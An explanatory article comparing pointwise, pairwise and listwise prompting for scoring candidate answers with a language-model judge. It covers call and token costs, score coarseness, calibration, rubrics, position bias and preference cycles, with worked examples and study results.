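# Pointwise, pairwise and listwise prompting: scoring candidate answers with a language model, and what each strategy costs

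## What it means to score a pool of answers with a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text, and if the text is a request to grade something, the continuation will usually be a grade. Developers commonly give a model a question and an answer, often one that another model wrote, and use its grade in place of a human rater's. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge", and the model that does the grading is the judge.

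There are often several answers to grade. An application drafts eight replies to a customer and should send only the best. A search engine has to rank a hundred passages. A teacher writing a multiple-choice quiz wants the wrong options that students will find most tempting. The answers to one question form a pool of n candidates, and the prompt writer decides how many candidates go into each prompt. Scoring is pointwise with one candidate per prompt, pairwise with two, and listwise with many or all of them. A pool of 20 can take 20 pointwise prompts, 190 pairwise prompts, or a single listwise prompt.

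### What goes in, and what should come out

The judge gets the question, the candidates and some instructions, and the same candidates can get quite different scores under different instructions. For example, the question might be "Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism?", with B.F. Skinner, Albert Bandura, Edward Thorndike and Ivan Pavlov as candidates. All four are wrong, since the expected answer is John B. Watson, so a judge instructed to score correctness should put them all near zero. If the judge is instructed to score plausibility instead, the scores should spread out, because some of these names are easier to mistake for the right one than others. *Wrong Answers Can Also Be Useful* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) defines a plausibility score as how likely an answer appears to be correct, whether or not it is. In its example, which concerns the capital of the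 USA, New York might get 0.95 and Memphis 0.15.

The output needed from the judge depends on the use. In best-of-n selection, where a system generates n answers to one question and keeps the one the judge ranks first, only the winner matters. The judge can get the order of the rest wrong without affecting the result. It can also score every answer far too high, as long as the error is the same for all of them, because adding 15 points to every candidate leaves the winner unchanged. Ties at the top do make the selection worse. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) gives the case of four candidates whose true quality is 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the system picks at random and gets about 0.74 on average, the same as with no judge.

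A search engine needs to put answers in order, at least for the first page of results, and not just pick the best one. But its scores don't have to be comparable from one question to the next. Qin, Jagerman and colleagues (2023) use this point to argue against pointwise ranking in *Large Language Models are Effective Text Rankers with Pairwise Ranking Prompting*. Sorting scores from separate prompts requires calibration, so that a given number means the same thing each time it appears. They argue that calibration is hard to achieve and unnecessary for ranking, because only relative order matters.

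Other uses need the numbers themselves. Suppose the four psychologists score 80, 70, 60 and 20. Scores of 80, 12, 10 and 5 would give the same winner and the same order, but a quiz writer would conclude that the question has one tempting wrong option instead of three. To find out whether Skinner is more tempting than a wrong answer to a chemistry question, the quiz writer also needs an 80 to mean the same thing for both questions, which comparing psychologists with one another can't establish. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests judges on students' mathematics solutions, lists grading against a rubric, feedback to learners and reward modeling (scoring a model's answers in order to train it) as uses that call for absolute judgments.

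*Dear Algo* (2026), a paper on search and recommendation, makes the general point that pointwise labels, pairwise preferences and numerical scores measure different things. A score can agree well with human raters and still not be calibrated. The paper also treats the model version, prompt, rubric, scale, threshold and method of drawing output from the model as a single instrument, which developers have to validate as a whole. On that view, a claim that a model is a good judge is incomplete unless it also specifies the rest of the instrument.

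### One question, three prompts

Here is the same pool under each strategy. The prompts are shorter than most used in practice, and the pointwise and pairwise outputs only illustrate the format.

A pointwise prompt contains one candidate:

> Question: Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism? Candidate answer: B.F. Skinner. How plausible is this answer, on a scale from 0 to 100? Reply with the number only.

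The model outputs a number for Skinner, say 75. Three more prompts, identical except for the name, produce numbers for Bandura, Thorndike and Pavlov. Each prompt names only one candidate, so the candidates are compared only afterwards, when somebody sorts the numbers.

A pairwise prompt contains two:

> Question: Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism? Answer A: B.F. Skinner. Answer B: Ivan Pavlov. Which answer is more likely to be correct? Reply with A or B only.

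The output is a letter, such as A, which doesn't show how far ahead Skinner is. Four candidates make six pairs, so a rule has to turn six results into an order. The simplest rule counts wins. Many designs run each pair twice with the names swapped, because the order of the candidates can change the judgment. Researchers call this position bias. *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction* (2025) applies pairwise comparison to quiz writing by having a language model compare wrong options two at a time and give its reasons.

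A listwise prompt contains the whole pool:

> Question: Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism? Candidate answers: B.F. Skinner, Albert Bandura, Edward Thorndike, Ivan Pavlov. Give each answer a plausibility score from 0 to 100. Reply with a list of names and scores.

The output is a list: Skinner 80, Bandura 70, Thorndike 60, Pavlov 20. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) got these scores in *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* from Meta's Llama 3.3, which wrote 20 wrong answers to the question and scored them all in the same output. Plausibility has no answer key, so a score that may seem low, such as Pavlov's 20, can only be checked against what people find convincing or what they actually get wrong. A listwise prompt can also ask for the names in order, without scores, which is the usual form in search.

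Prompts used in practice tend to be more detailed. The pointwise template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) casts the judge as an expert evaluator, lists helpfulness, accuracy and clarity as the criteria, and requires a step-by-step analysis before a score from 1 to 10. The analysis makes the output many times longer than a bare number.

### Where the names come from

The three names predate prompting and come from learning to rank, a branch of machine learning that trains models to order things such as search results. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2007), in *Learning to Rank*, used "pairwise approach" for methods that learn from pairs of documents and proposed a "listwise approach" that learns from whole lists. Xia, Liu and colleagues (2008), in *Listwise Approach to Learning to Rank*, set out all three. Pointwise methods turn ranking into predicting a value or a class for single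 objects, pairwise methods turn it into classifying pairs, and listwise methods learn the ranked list itself. These names describe how a model is trained, not what it takes as input afterward. In practice, as Xia and colleagues note, a ranking function usually scores one object at a time and then sorts, and that holds after listwise training too.

When language models began ranking documents, the terms pointwise, pairwise and listwise came to describe the model's input as well. In *Multi-Stage Document Ranking with BERT*, Nogueira, Yang and colleagues (2019) built two rankers on BERT, an early language model from Google. The pointwise ranker, monoBERT, read the search query with one document, and the pairwise ranker, duoBERT, read it with two. By 2023, other groups were trying listwise prompts on OpenAI's models while Qin and colleagues worked on pairwise ones. Zhuang, Zhuang and colleagues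 (2024) then compared all three in one experimental framework for ranking passages in *A Setwise Approach for Effective and Highly Efficient Zero-shot Ranking*. The terms are now also used for grading model answers, and *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) lists pointwise, pairwise and listwise as the forms of judging.

The papers of 2007 and 2008 both reported that listwise training gave better rankings. That finding is about how to train a ranker, so it is not evidence that a listwise prompt beats a pairwise one.

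### Calls, tokens and growth

A call is one prompt sent to the judge and the output it returns. Models read and write in tokens, units of text that are often part of a word, and providers bill by the token. Input tokens make up the prompt, and output tokens make up the reply. According to Zhuang and colleagues, a ranking method's efficiency depends on two quantities, the number of calls and the number of tokens the model generates in each. Generating tokens takes time because the model writes them one after another, with a further pass through the network for each.

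Before it writes a token, the model computes a probability for each token it could write next. The software normally keeps one token and discards the probabilities. Suppose a judge scores from 1 to 9 and, for one candidate, puts a probability of 0.5 on "8", 0.3 on "7" and 0.2 on "6". The most likely output is 8, but the expected score, the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is 7.3. For another candidate the judge might put 0.9 on "8" and 0.1 on "9". The most likely output is again 8, but the expected score is 8.1, so the expected scores separate two candidates that would otherwise tie. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compare these two ways of reading the score. Access to the probabilities depends on the provider. Qin and colleagues point out that GPT-4's interface did not supply them in 2023.

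Researchers use big O notation, from computer science, to describe how the number of model calls grows with the number of candidates, n. Pointwise prompting takes O(n) calls, which means that the number grows in proportion to n and doubling the candidates doubles the calls. A pairwise design that compares every candidate with every other takes O(n²) calls, so doubling the candidates takes about four times as many. A single listwise prompt that holds every candidate is O(1), because the number of calls stays the same whatever the size of the pool. The notation drops constant factors, so a pairwise design is O(n²) whether it compares each pair once, which takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or 190 for 20 candidates, or in both orders, which takes 380. It also ignores the length of each call, although the listwise prompt gets longer with every candidate.

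### Measuring whether the judge got it right

Several measures of accuracy are common, and the same ranking can score well on one and very badly on another. Suppose a panel of psychology teachers ranks the four names by how tempting they are: Skinner, Pavlov, Thorndike, Bandura. The listwise scores above gave Skinner, Bandura, Thorndike, Pavlov.

Agreement with human preferences is the share of pairs in which the judge and the people favor the same candidate. Here they agree on the three pairs that include Skinner and disagree on the other three, so agreement is 50%, no better than chance. Wang and colleagues count a tie from the judge as half a success, so a judge that tied every pair would also get 50%.

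Rank correlation compares two full rankings on a scale from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's version subtracts the share of pairs that the rankings order differently from the share they order the same way, which gives 0 here. Spearman's version uses the difference between each candidate's two ranks and gives 0.2.

Top-1 accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge's first choice is the true best answer. The judge gets this question right because both orders start with Skinner.

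NDCG, short for normalized discounted cumulative gain, is a search metric that measures how well a ranking puts good items near the top. The formula divides each item's grade by the base-2 logarithm of one more than its position, so a good item counts for less the further down it sits. It then adds up the results and divides by the total for the ideal order. If the teachers' ranking translates into grades of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the judge's order totals 4.36 out of a possible 4.76, and its NDCG is 0.92. NDCG@10 counts only the first ten positions.

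| Measure | Judge's order | Perfect order | Teachers' order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on pairs | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Kendall's rank correlation | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
| Top-1 | right | right | wrong |
| NDCG | 0.92 | 1 | 0.61 |

The NDCG of 0.92 in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because even the worst possible order would score 0.61 on a pool this small.

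Recovery is another measure for best-of-n selection. It is the share of the possible gain over random choice that the judge's picks achieve. A judge that always finds the best candidate has a recovery of 100%, one that does only as well as chance has 0%, and one that does worse than chance has a negative recovery. In Landesberg's pool of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, a judge that picks the second-best answer has a recovery of about −27%, even though most people would call that pick a near miss. A random draw does better on average because it has a one-in-four chance of landing on the 0.90.

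Whether a judge looks usable can depend on the measure. Landesberg had the August 2025 version of GPT-5 score four candidate answers for each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Across all answers, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would accept. Yet top-1 accuracy was 31.6%, compared with about 25% for random picking, and recovery was 21.0%. Within a single prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Most of the variation in both sets of scores, 74% for the judge and 81% for the reference, was between prompts. Some prompts drew good answers from every model and others drew poor ones, and the judge's scores often reflected this difference. That raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among four answers to the same prompt.

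## Pointwise scoring: one answer per prompt

To set up pointwise scoring, the prompt writer chooses a rubric for what the judge should reward and a scale of numbers it can use and, ideally, defines what those numbers mean. For each candidate, a program inserts the answer into the prompt, sends the prompt to the judge and reads the score from the reply. Once every candidate has a score, the program sorts them.

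A fuller version of the Skinner prompt might look like this:

> Question: Who is regarded as the father of modern behaviorism? Candidate answer: B.F. Skinner. Score how tempting this answer would be for a first-year psychology student. 10: most students would accept it. 5: some students would hesitate over it. 0: no student would consider it. Reply with a whole number from 0 to 10.

*Likert or Not* (Godfrey, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar layout for search. The prompt contains the query, the first 300 words of one document, and a description of every number from 0 to 10. A 10 is a "Perfect match, addresses all aspects of the query comprehensively", and a 5 is an "Average match, partially relevant to the query". The judge returns one integer.

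### Yes, no and calibration

Many early pointwise rankers asked a simpler question: is this passage relevant to the query, yes or no? Two answers can't put a hundred passages in order, so the method also used the probability that the model gave to its answer. Qin and colleagues state the formula this way:

- score = 1 + p(Yes), if the output is Yes
- score = 1 − p(No), if the output is No

A passage that gets a Yes with probability 0.9 scores 1.9, and one that gets a Yes with probability 0.6 scores 1.6. A No with probability 0.7 scores 0.3. Every Yes scores above 1 and every No below 1, and the model's confidence sets the order within each group. The probabilities break most ties, but they measure how sure the model is that a passage is relevant, which isn't quite the same as how relevant it is.

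The 1.9 and the 1.6 come from separate prompts, so the sort works only if the model is calibrated across them. Suppose the model leans toward Yes whenever a passage repeats the query's words. An off-topic passage that repeats them could get 0.9 while a better passage in different words gets 0.6, and the sort would rank the off-topic passage higher. The same can happen with scores from 0 to 100, though an error that is equal for every candidate doesn't change the order.

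### Independent calls

Pointwise calls are independent, so a developer can send them all at once. Adding a 21st candidate takes one more call and leaves the existing 20 scores unchanged, whereas a round robin would need 20 new comparisons. Because each prompt contains only one candidate, its score can't be affected by the order of the candidates or the quality of the others.

Developers can also compare a pointwise score with a fixed threshold. A customer service application might send the best of its eight drafts only if that draft scores at least 80, and otherwise transfer the conversation to a person. A series of comparisons would produce a winner even if all eight drafts were bad.

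Scoring each answer independently can make the scores inconsistent, though. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) notes that simple graders have no memory of previous decisions and no way to detect inconsistency, and that human graders rarely work like this. A teacher who has just taken two points off for a missing unit will usually do the same on the next exam, but a model that grades each exam in a fresh call might not. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) treats such drift as one of three main sources of failure in rubric scoring. It settles how to interpret the rubric in advance, and its results got worse without that step. Each call also has to process the whole rubric again, as *RubriX* (2026) notes, so longer descriptions of the levels add to the computation for every candidate.

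### Why close candidates tie

The main weakness of pointwise scoring is that its scores are coarse. Suppose a judge gives four draft replies 80, 80, 80 and 70, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4. The judge puts no pair in the wrong order, and its agreement on pairs is 75% with ties counted as half. But it rules out only the worst draft, so the program must pick among the other three at random. The program finds the best draft a third of the time, and its picks have an average quality of 0.73, compared with 0.65 for a random draw from all four. This is a recovery of 33% of the possible gain over a random draw.

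A 0–100 scale has room to prevent this, by giving one answer an 81 and another an 83, but judges leave most of it unused. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B) score 15,406 model-written answers to 4,000 prompts. On the 0–100 scale, each judge used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible values. Multiples of five made up 75% of Nemotron's scores, 96% of Qwen's and nearly all of DeepSeek's. Four numbers (85, 75, 45 and 65) accounted for 70% of DeepSeek's scores.

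Even a count of 37 values overstates the scale's resolution, because it gives a value that appears once the same weight as one that appears thousands of times. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculated how many equally used levels would produce the same rate of ties. They got 7 to 10 for the 0–100 scale and 3 to 4 for a 1–5 scale, so 20 times as many points gave only two to three times as many effective levels. OpenAI's GPT-5, as tested by Landesberg, also used few of the available scores, producing only about 20 distinct values between 0 and 100.

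Part of the problem is how the software reads the score. Gondara and colleagues kept only the judge's most likely output, but note that using expected scores, which average the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, would make even a 1–5 scale effectively continuous.

Some judges also give mostly high scores. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), a study of research-level mathematics, had several models rate solutions from 1 to 10. The Qwen3 judges' scores were concentrated near 10, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS judges used much more of the range. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), two judges gave average scores between 7 and 8 even to the rejected answers in a set of preference pairs. A developer who changes the judge may therefore get scores that cover more or less of the scale, even with the same prompt.

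### The size of the scale

Gondara and colleagues had the same three judges score the same answers on scales of different sizes. The "best answer" in this table is the one with the highest score from GPT-4, which served as the reference instead of human raters. Each range covers the three judges.

| Scale | Prompts with a tie for the top score | Prompts where the judge's pick was a best answer |
|---|---|---|
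| Accept or reject | 77–78% | 48–51% |
| 1–5 | 60–66% | 48–58% |
| 0–100 | 40–47% | 54–62% |

Picking at random would have found a best answer 36% of the time. The longest scale did best at choosing one answer with every judge, but with two of the judges it still left ties for the top score in more than 40% of prompts.

Tau-b, a common version of Kendall's rank correlation, would have led to the opposite choice. It adjusts for ties in a way that favors coarse scores, and accept/reject had the highest tau-b of any format for two of the three judges. In a small example from Gondara and colleagues, the true order is a, b, c, and the judge accepts a and b and rejects c. Tau-b is about 0.82, yet a program that uses these verdicts picks the best answer, a, only half the time.

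The advantage of finer scales also shrank in a less demanding use. Gondara and colleagues had DeepSeek select training data under each format, then trained small models on the selected data. Most selections beat random data, but no format was reliably better than another. Their tests could have missed small differences.

Godfrey and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons of strategies for search underrated pointwise scoring by giving it too few labels. In 2023, Qin and colleagues tested FLAN-UL2, an open Google model, on a benchmark of 43 search queries. It reached an NDCG@10 of 0.65 with the yes/no method, which has only two labels, and 0.72 when it compared every pair. Results like these encouraged the view that language models are better at relative judgments than absolute ones.

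GPT-4o first scored the top 100 keyword search results for each query on scales of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 points. For comparison, it also ranked the results using listwise prompts of 20 documents each. The table gives NDCG@10 for three of the ten public datasets and the average across all ten.

| Method | TREC-DL 2019 (web search) | SciFact (scientific claims) | Touché (arguments) | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
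| Pointwise, 2 points | 0.645 | 0.706 | 0.427 | 0.527 |
| Pointwise, 3 points | 0.711 | 0.730 | 0.417 | 0.558 |
| Pointwise, 5 points | 0.736 | 0.744 | 0.400 | 0.568 |
| Pointwise, 7 points | 0.747 | 0.758 | 0.387 | 0.574 |
| Pointwise, 11 points | 0.737 | 0.753 | 0.359 | 0.571 |
| Listwise | 0.747 | 0.799 | 0.373 | 0.585 |

Expanding the scale from 2 points to 11 closed about three-quarters of the average gap to listwise ranking. Adding a third label closed more than half of the gap, and going beyond seven brought no further gain on average. Touché, a dataset about finding arguments, showed the opposite trend. Godfrey and colleagues suspect that their generic relevance prompt didn't suit it.

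They then compared the 11-point scale with two listwise methods, using four judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. All four date from 2024 and are far behind the strongest models of December 2026. Listwise ranking was significantly better in 9 of the 40 combinations of judge and dataset, all on the same three datasets. It also used about 3.4 times as many tokens, because its prompts overlapped.

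That is good evidence against a large general advantage for listwise ranking, but it doesn't show that the two are equal. Two of the datasets have only 43 and 54 queries, so a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. Which method does better also seems to depend on the judge. The listwise method in the table scored higher on nine of the ten datasets with GPT-4o, while pointwise scoring was ahead on eight with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

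The models may also have seen the public datasets in training, which could make the two methods look more alike than they are. Godfrey and colleagues therefore built two private datasets from documents on US tax law, with 334 queries and relevance labels from experts. Listwise ranking did better on these with all three judges, and all but one of the differences were significant. On full documents, the sliding-window listwise method raised NDCG@10 from 0.619 to 0.645 for GPT-4o and from 0.564 to 0.626 for Llama. This is probably the cleaner test, though the margin was modest for the stronger judges.

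Pointwise scoring did better when the scores themselves mattered. Godfrey and colleagues had the judges return scores along with their listwise rankings, and measured how well each set of scores separated relevant documents from irrelevant ones. Depending on the measure, both listwise methods were significantly worse than pointwise scoring in 15 to 17 of the 40 combinations. At least one listwise method was significantly better in 10. Someone applying a threshold might reasonably prefer pointwise scores even where a listwise prompt gives the better order.

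A wider scale doesn't necessarily bring a model's scores closer to human ones. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had 12 graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, score 150 items on three scales. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters give identical scores and falls as their scores diverge. Between the average human score and the average model score, it was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. Raters could use fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the scale, not the number of levels. The best scale also varied by task, with 0–100 best for sentence similarity and 0–10 best for open-ended chatbot answers, though each group had only 25 items. The overall lead of 0–5 over 0–100 is small, so it is weak evidence for preferring 0–5.

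Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, found a steeper decline with more labels. Their judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, matched the reference label on 76% of students' science answers when it chose between two labels and on 57% when it chose among five. Agreement corrected for chance also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34, so the lower odds of guessing the right label don't fully explain the drop. But the five labels were categories such as "contradictory" and "irrelevant", not steps from bad to good, and matching labels exactly is a stricter test than putting answers in the correct order.

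### Rubrics and reference answers

A pointwise judge has no other candidates to compare an answer with, so its scores need another standard. Prompt writers can supply a description of what earns each score, a reference answer that deserves full marks, or both.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed these anchors in stages. The judges, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, graded answers to 12 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. With the criteria and the official answer in the prompt, the intraclass correlation between judges was 0.880. Removing the criteria left it almost unchanged at 0.888, but removing the official answer too lowered it to 0.628 and raised scores by 7% of full marks.

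The damage depended on whether the judge could work out the answer for itself. On a mathematics question, the scores separated strong answers from weak ones as well as before. On questions that a judge could only check against the key, the spread of scores shrank to about a third of its earlier size. None of the guidance helped with essays. Even with a 26-level rubric, the six writers' scores differed by at most 4% of full marks. Lin had no human markers, so it's unclear whether the essays really were that similar.

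Lin's study also includes a check that any developer could easily copy. The judges graded an empty answer sheet and a sheet of official answers along with the real answers. The empty sheet got zero in all 432 gradings, and the official answers averaged 99% of full marks. A judge that fails this test has no usable scale, but one that passes may still give the wrong scores in the middle of the range.

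Criteria seem to matter more in law. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that on German exams GPT-5 agreed with human graders more when given a grading scheme than when given a sample solution, and most when given both. This is probably because many of Lin's questions have one right answer, while a legal problem can have several defensible solutions, so a single reference can mislead the judge. In one German study that *SoK* describes, reasoning that differed from the reference solution was one of the main sources of disagreement between the judge and the human graders.

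*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on German law exams graded from 0 to 18. It measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 for identical grades, and penalizes large differences most. With both a rubric and a sample solution, the best result in public law was 0.911, about the same as between human graders, though this was based on only 16 exams. The best result in criminal law was 0.599. Earlier work on the same criminal law papers, using older models with neither a rubric nor a sample solution, had found almost no correlation with human grades. Because the models also changed, the improvement can't be attributed to the rubric and sample solution alone. A US study summarized in *GradeLegal* gives a cleaner comparison. On 205 law school exams, the correlation between GPT-5's grades and the professors' was up to 0.80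 without explicit guidance and up to 0.93 with a detailed rubric.

Even with good anchors, a judge's scores can be far from those of human graders. In *RealMath-Eval*, four recent models graded 224 solutions by high school students, with a reference solution and a step-by-step rubric in every prompt. The best model, Qwen 3.5 Plus, gave exactly the expert's score 38% of the time, while two human graders agreed exactly on 82% of a sample of 50. When Gemini 3 Pro was off by two points or more, the most common reason was that it mishandled errors, often by giving partial credit that the rubric didn't allow. Gemini 3 Pro matched the expert's score on 68% of solutions written by language models. Lin's judges also graded answers written by models, and Lin measured only whether the judges agreed with one another, so their high reliability may not carry over to real students' work.

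## Pairwise comparison, and turning verdicts into scores

In a pairwise prompt, the judge can compare two candidates directly, so it doesn't have to apply the same scale across a hundred separate calls. But the judge returns only verdicts on pairs, and a program has to turn them into scores.

### One comparison, run twice

The prompt that Qin and colleagues used for search in 2023 gives the model a query and two passages, asks which passage is more relevant, and tells the model to output "Passage A" or "Passage B". To guard against position bias, their method, Pairwise Ranking Prompting, sends each pair in both orders. It counts a preference only if the two verdicts agree, and otherwise records a tie. For Skinner and Pavlov there are four possible outcomes:

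| Verdict with Skinner first | Verdict with Pavlov first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A (Skinner) | B (Skinner) | Skinner wins |
| B (Pavlov) | A (Pavlov) | Pavlov wins |
| A (Skinner) | A (Pavlov) | Tie |
| B (Pavlov) | B (Skinner) | Tie |

A tie under this rule means that the verdict changed when the order of the candidates changed. This can happen because the candidates are close or because the judge strongly favors one position, so a tie doesn't show that the judge found them equal.

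A program that can read the judge's probabilities can average them across the two orders, which keeps information that Qin's rule discards. Suppose the judge gives Skinner a probability of 0.9 when he is listed first and 0.4 when he is listed second. Qin's rule records a tie because the two verdicts disagree, but the average of 0.65 still favors Skinner. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) use this average in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*.

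The prompt can also offer a tie as a third answer, though judges may not use it much. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five models on questions that divide people, such as moral dilemmas and matters of taste. In early trials, GPT-4o rarely stayed neutral unless the prompt listed neutrality as an option. Even when they could choose a tie, the models took sides far more often when judging two opposing arguments than when answering the questions themselves. Some of those verdicts may be fair, since one argument can be better written than the other even if the question has no settled answer.

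### Why comparing can be easier than rating

The main argument for comparison is that differences between the candidates show the judge what to check. If two draft replies give different refund deadlines, the judge can see that the deadline needs checking, whereas a judge that reads one draft alone might accept its deadline. A single call also applies the same reading of the question and the rubric to both candidates, which separate calls can't guarantee. The output is simple too, and Qin and colleagues found that only about 0.02% of their models' pairwise outputs broke the required format.

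*Who can we trust?* (2026) describes pairwise judgments as generally more stable than absolute scores and closer to human ones. Some of the early evidence is weak because it compared pairwise prompts with pointwise prompts that offered only two labels. Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues ran a more demanding test with recent models in *Tampered ML* (2026). They took experiment proposals from published machine learning papers and had a model insert one methodological flaw into a copy of each. The judge has to pick the sounder version. The median proposal is about 1,050 words, and the median edit changes only 2% of the text.

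On 1,000 of these pairs, the judges also scored each proposal alone from 0 to 100. Each proposal got three scores, and the judge counted as correct if the sound version had the higher average, with ties counted as half. Every model did worse this way than in single pairwise comparisons, by 4 to 19 percentage points. The best pointwise result was 68.8%, from Claude Opus 5. Pointwise scoring used six calls per pair and pairwise comparison only two, so too few calls can't explain the gap. Writing a fixed rubric for each item didn't close the gap.

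This is good evidence that a direct contrast helps, but the test suits comparison unusually well. When two texts are 98% identical, the difference points almost directly to the flaw. Two answers written independently differ in nearly every sentence, and most of those differences don't matter. Ebadian and colleagues also point out that a reviewer usually has to assess a single proposal without a matching version, so they think the pairwise results overstate how well the models would review proposals.

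### Position bias

Position bias can affect even a judge that understands the material. In the full set of 1,858 pairs, Claude Opus 4.6 picked the sound proposal in about 66% of single comparisons, but it did so in both orders for only 43% of pairs. It therefore split its verdicts on about 46% of pairs and was wrong both times on about 11%. Qin's rule would turn the split verdicts into ties. About 80% of the remaining verdicts would be right, up from 66%, but almost half of the pairs would be left undecided.

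Stronger judges lose less. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 were right in 86–88% of single comparisons and in both orders for 78–79% of pairs, so the rule would tie only about one pair in six. (Fable 5 declined some items, and its figures use Opus 5's answers for those.)

Opus 4.6 could identify the planted flaw in one order, then choose the flawed proposal when the order was swapped. Ebadian and colleagues had another model read its explanations in cases where it got one order right, and in 92% of them Opus had identified the flaw, so it wasn't simply guessing.

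Position matters most when the candidates are close. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models compare six answers to each of 650 questions, two at a time, with each pair shown in both orders. In the easy set, the six answers came from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table gives the share of pairs in which the second verdict contradicted the first.

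| Judge | Answers from six models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7% | 25% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 57% |
| Graduate students | 15% | 33% |

Best-of-n selection usually resembles the hard set, because one model writes all the candidates. The figures include some randomness as well as position bias, since a model can change its verdict even when the order stays the same. The student figures come from 50 sampled questions and compare two different people, so they also include personal disagreement.

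Position bias can favor either answer, so a developer can't correct for it by assuming that judges prefer the first. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. When swapping the order changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict, the model chose the second summary both times in 794 of 908 cases and the first both times in only one. GPT-4o mini chose the second both times in 273 of 329 such cases. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o mini mostly preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. The direction apparently depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model.

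Running both orders is the most direct remedy. Choosing one order at random avoids the extra calls, but it only balances the bias over many pairs, so any single verdict can still be biased. Feng and colleagues also had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced contradictions between orders by 16%, which supports their explanation that judges change their criteria from one pair to the next. A panel of three strong judges reduced contradictions on the hard set by only 2% compared with its best member. Having copies of one model debate the answers usually made matters worse.

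Scoring candidates one at a time doesn't remove every order effect. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that the order of the criteria in a rubric can also affect scores. Balancing that order changed the top-ranked answer for 21–38% of prompts, even with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least overall bias.

### Cycles

Suppose a judge compares the four psychologists and both orders agree on every pair:

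- Skinner beats Pavlov and Thorndike.
- Pavlov beats Thorndike and Bandura.
- Thorndike beats Bandura.
- Bandura beats Skinner.

Five of the six verdicts match the teachers' ranking of Skinner, Pavlov, Thorndike, Bandura. The sixth puts Bandura above Skinner, which creates a cycle because Skinner beats Pavlov and Pavlov beats Bandura. Thorndike forms another cycle with Skinner and Bandura, so no ranking can satisfy all six verdicts. Wang and colleagues note that pointwise scores can't produce cycles, because numbers can always be sorted.

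A program can count cycles of three from the number of wins alone. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, use a formula from classical statistics for a full set of comparisons without ties:

cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − the sum of w(w − 1)/2 over all candidates

Here w is a candidate's number of wins. The first term is the number of groups of three candidates. The second is the number of those groups without a cycle, since each of these has exactly one candidate that beats both of the others. Skinner and Pavlov have two wins each, and Thorndike and Bandura have one each, so the number of groups with a cycle is 4 − (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) = 2.

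The coefficient of consistency is 1 minus the ratio of the number of cycles to the largest number possible. Four candidates can form at most two cycles, so this example has a coefficient of 0, the worst value, even though only one verdict is out of line. With 20 candidates, the same upset, in which the last candidate beats the first, creates 18 of a possible 330 cycles, and the coefficient is 0.95. A low coefficient in a small pool may therefore reflect a single odd verdict.

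Xu and colleagues measured cycles on AlpacaEval, a set of instructions for chatbots, using two older judges. They compared the answers of three chatbots at a time and averaged the results from both answer orders. GPT-4 Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4.0% of instructions when the chatbots differed clearly in quality, and on 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5 Turbo's were inconsistent on 21–23% regardless of the gap in quality. Position bias explained only part of the inconsistency. Wang and colleagues also found fewer cycles with GPT-4o than with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

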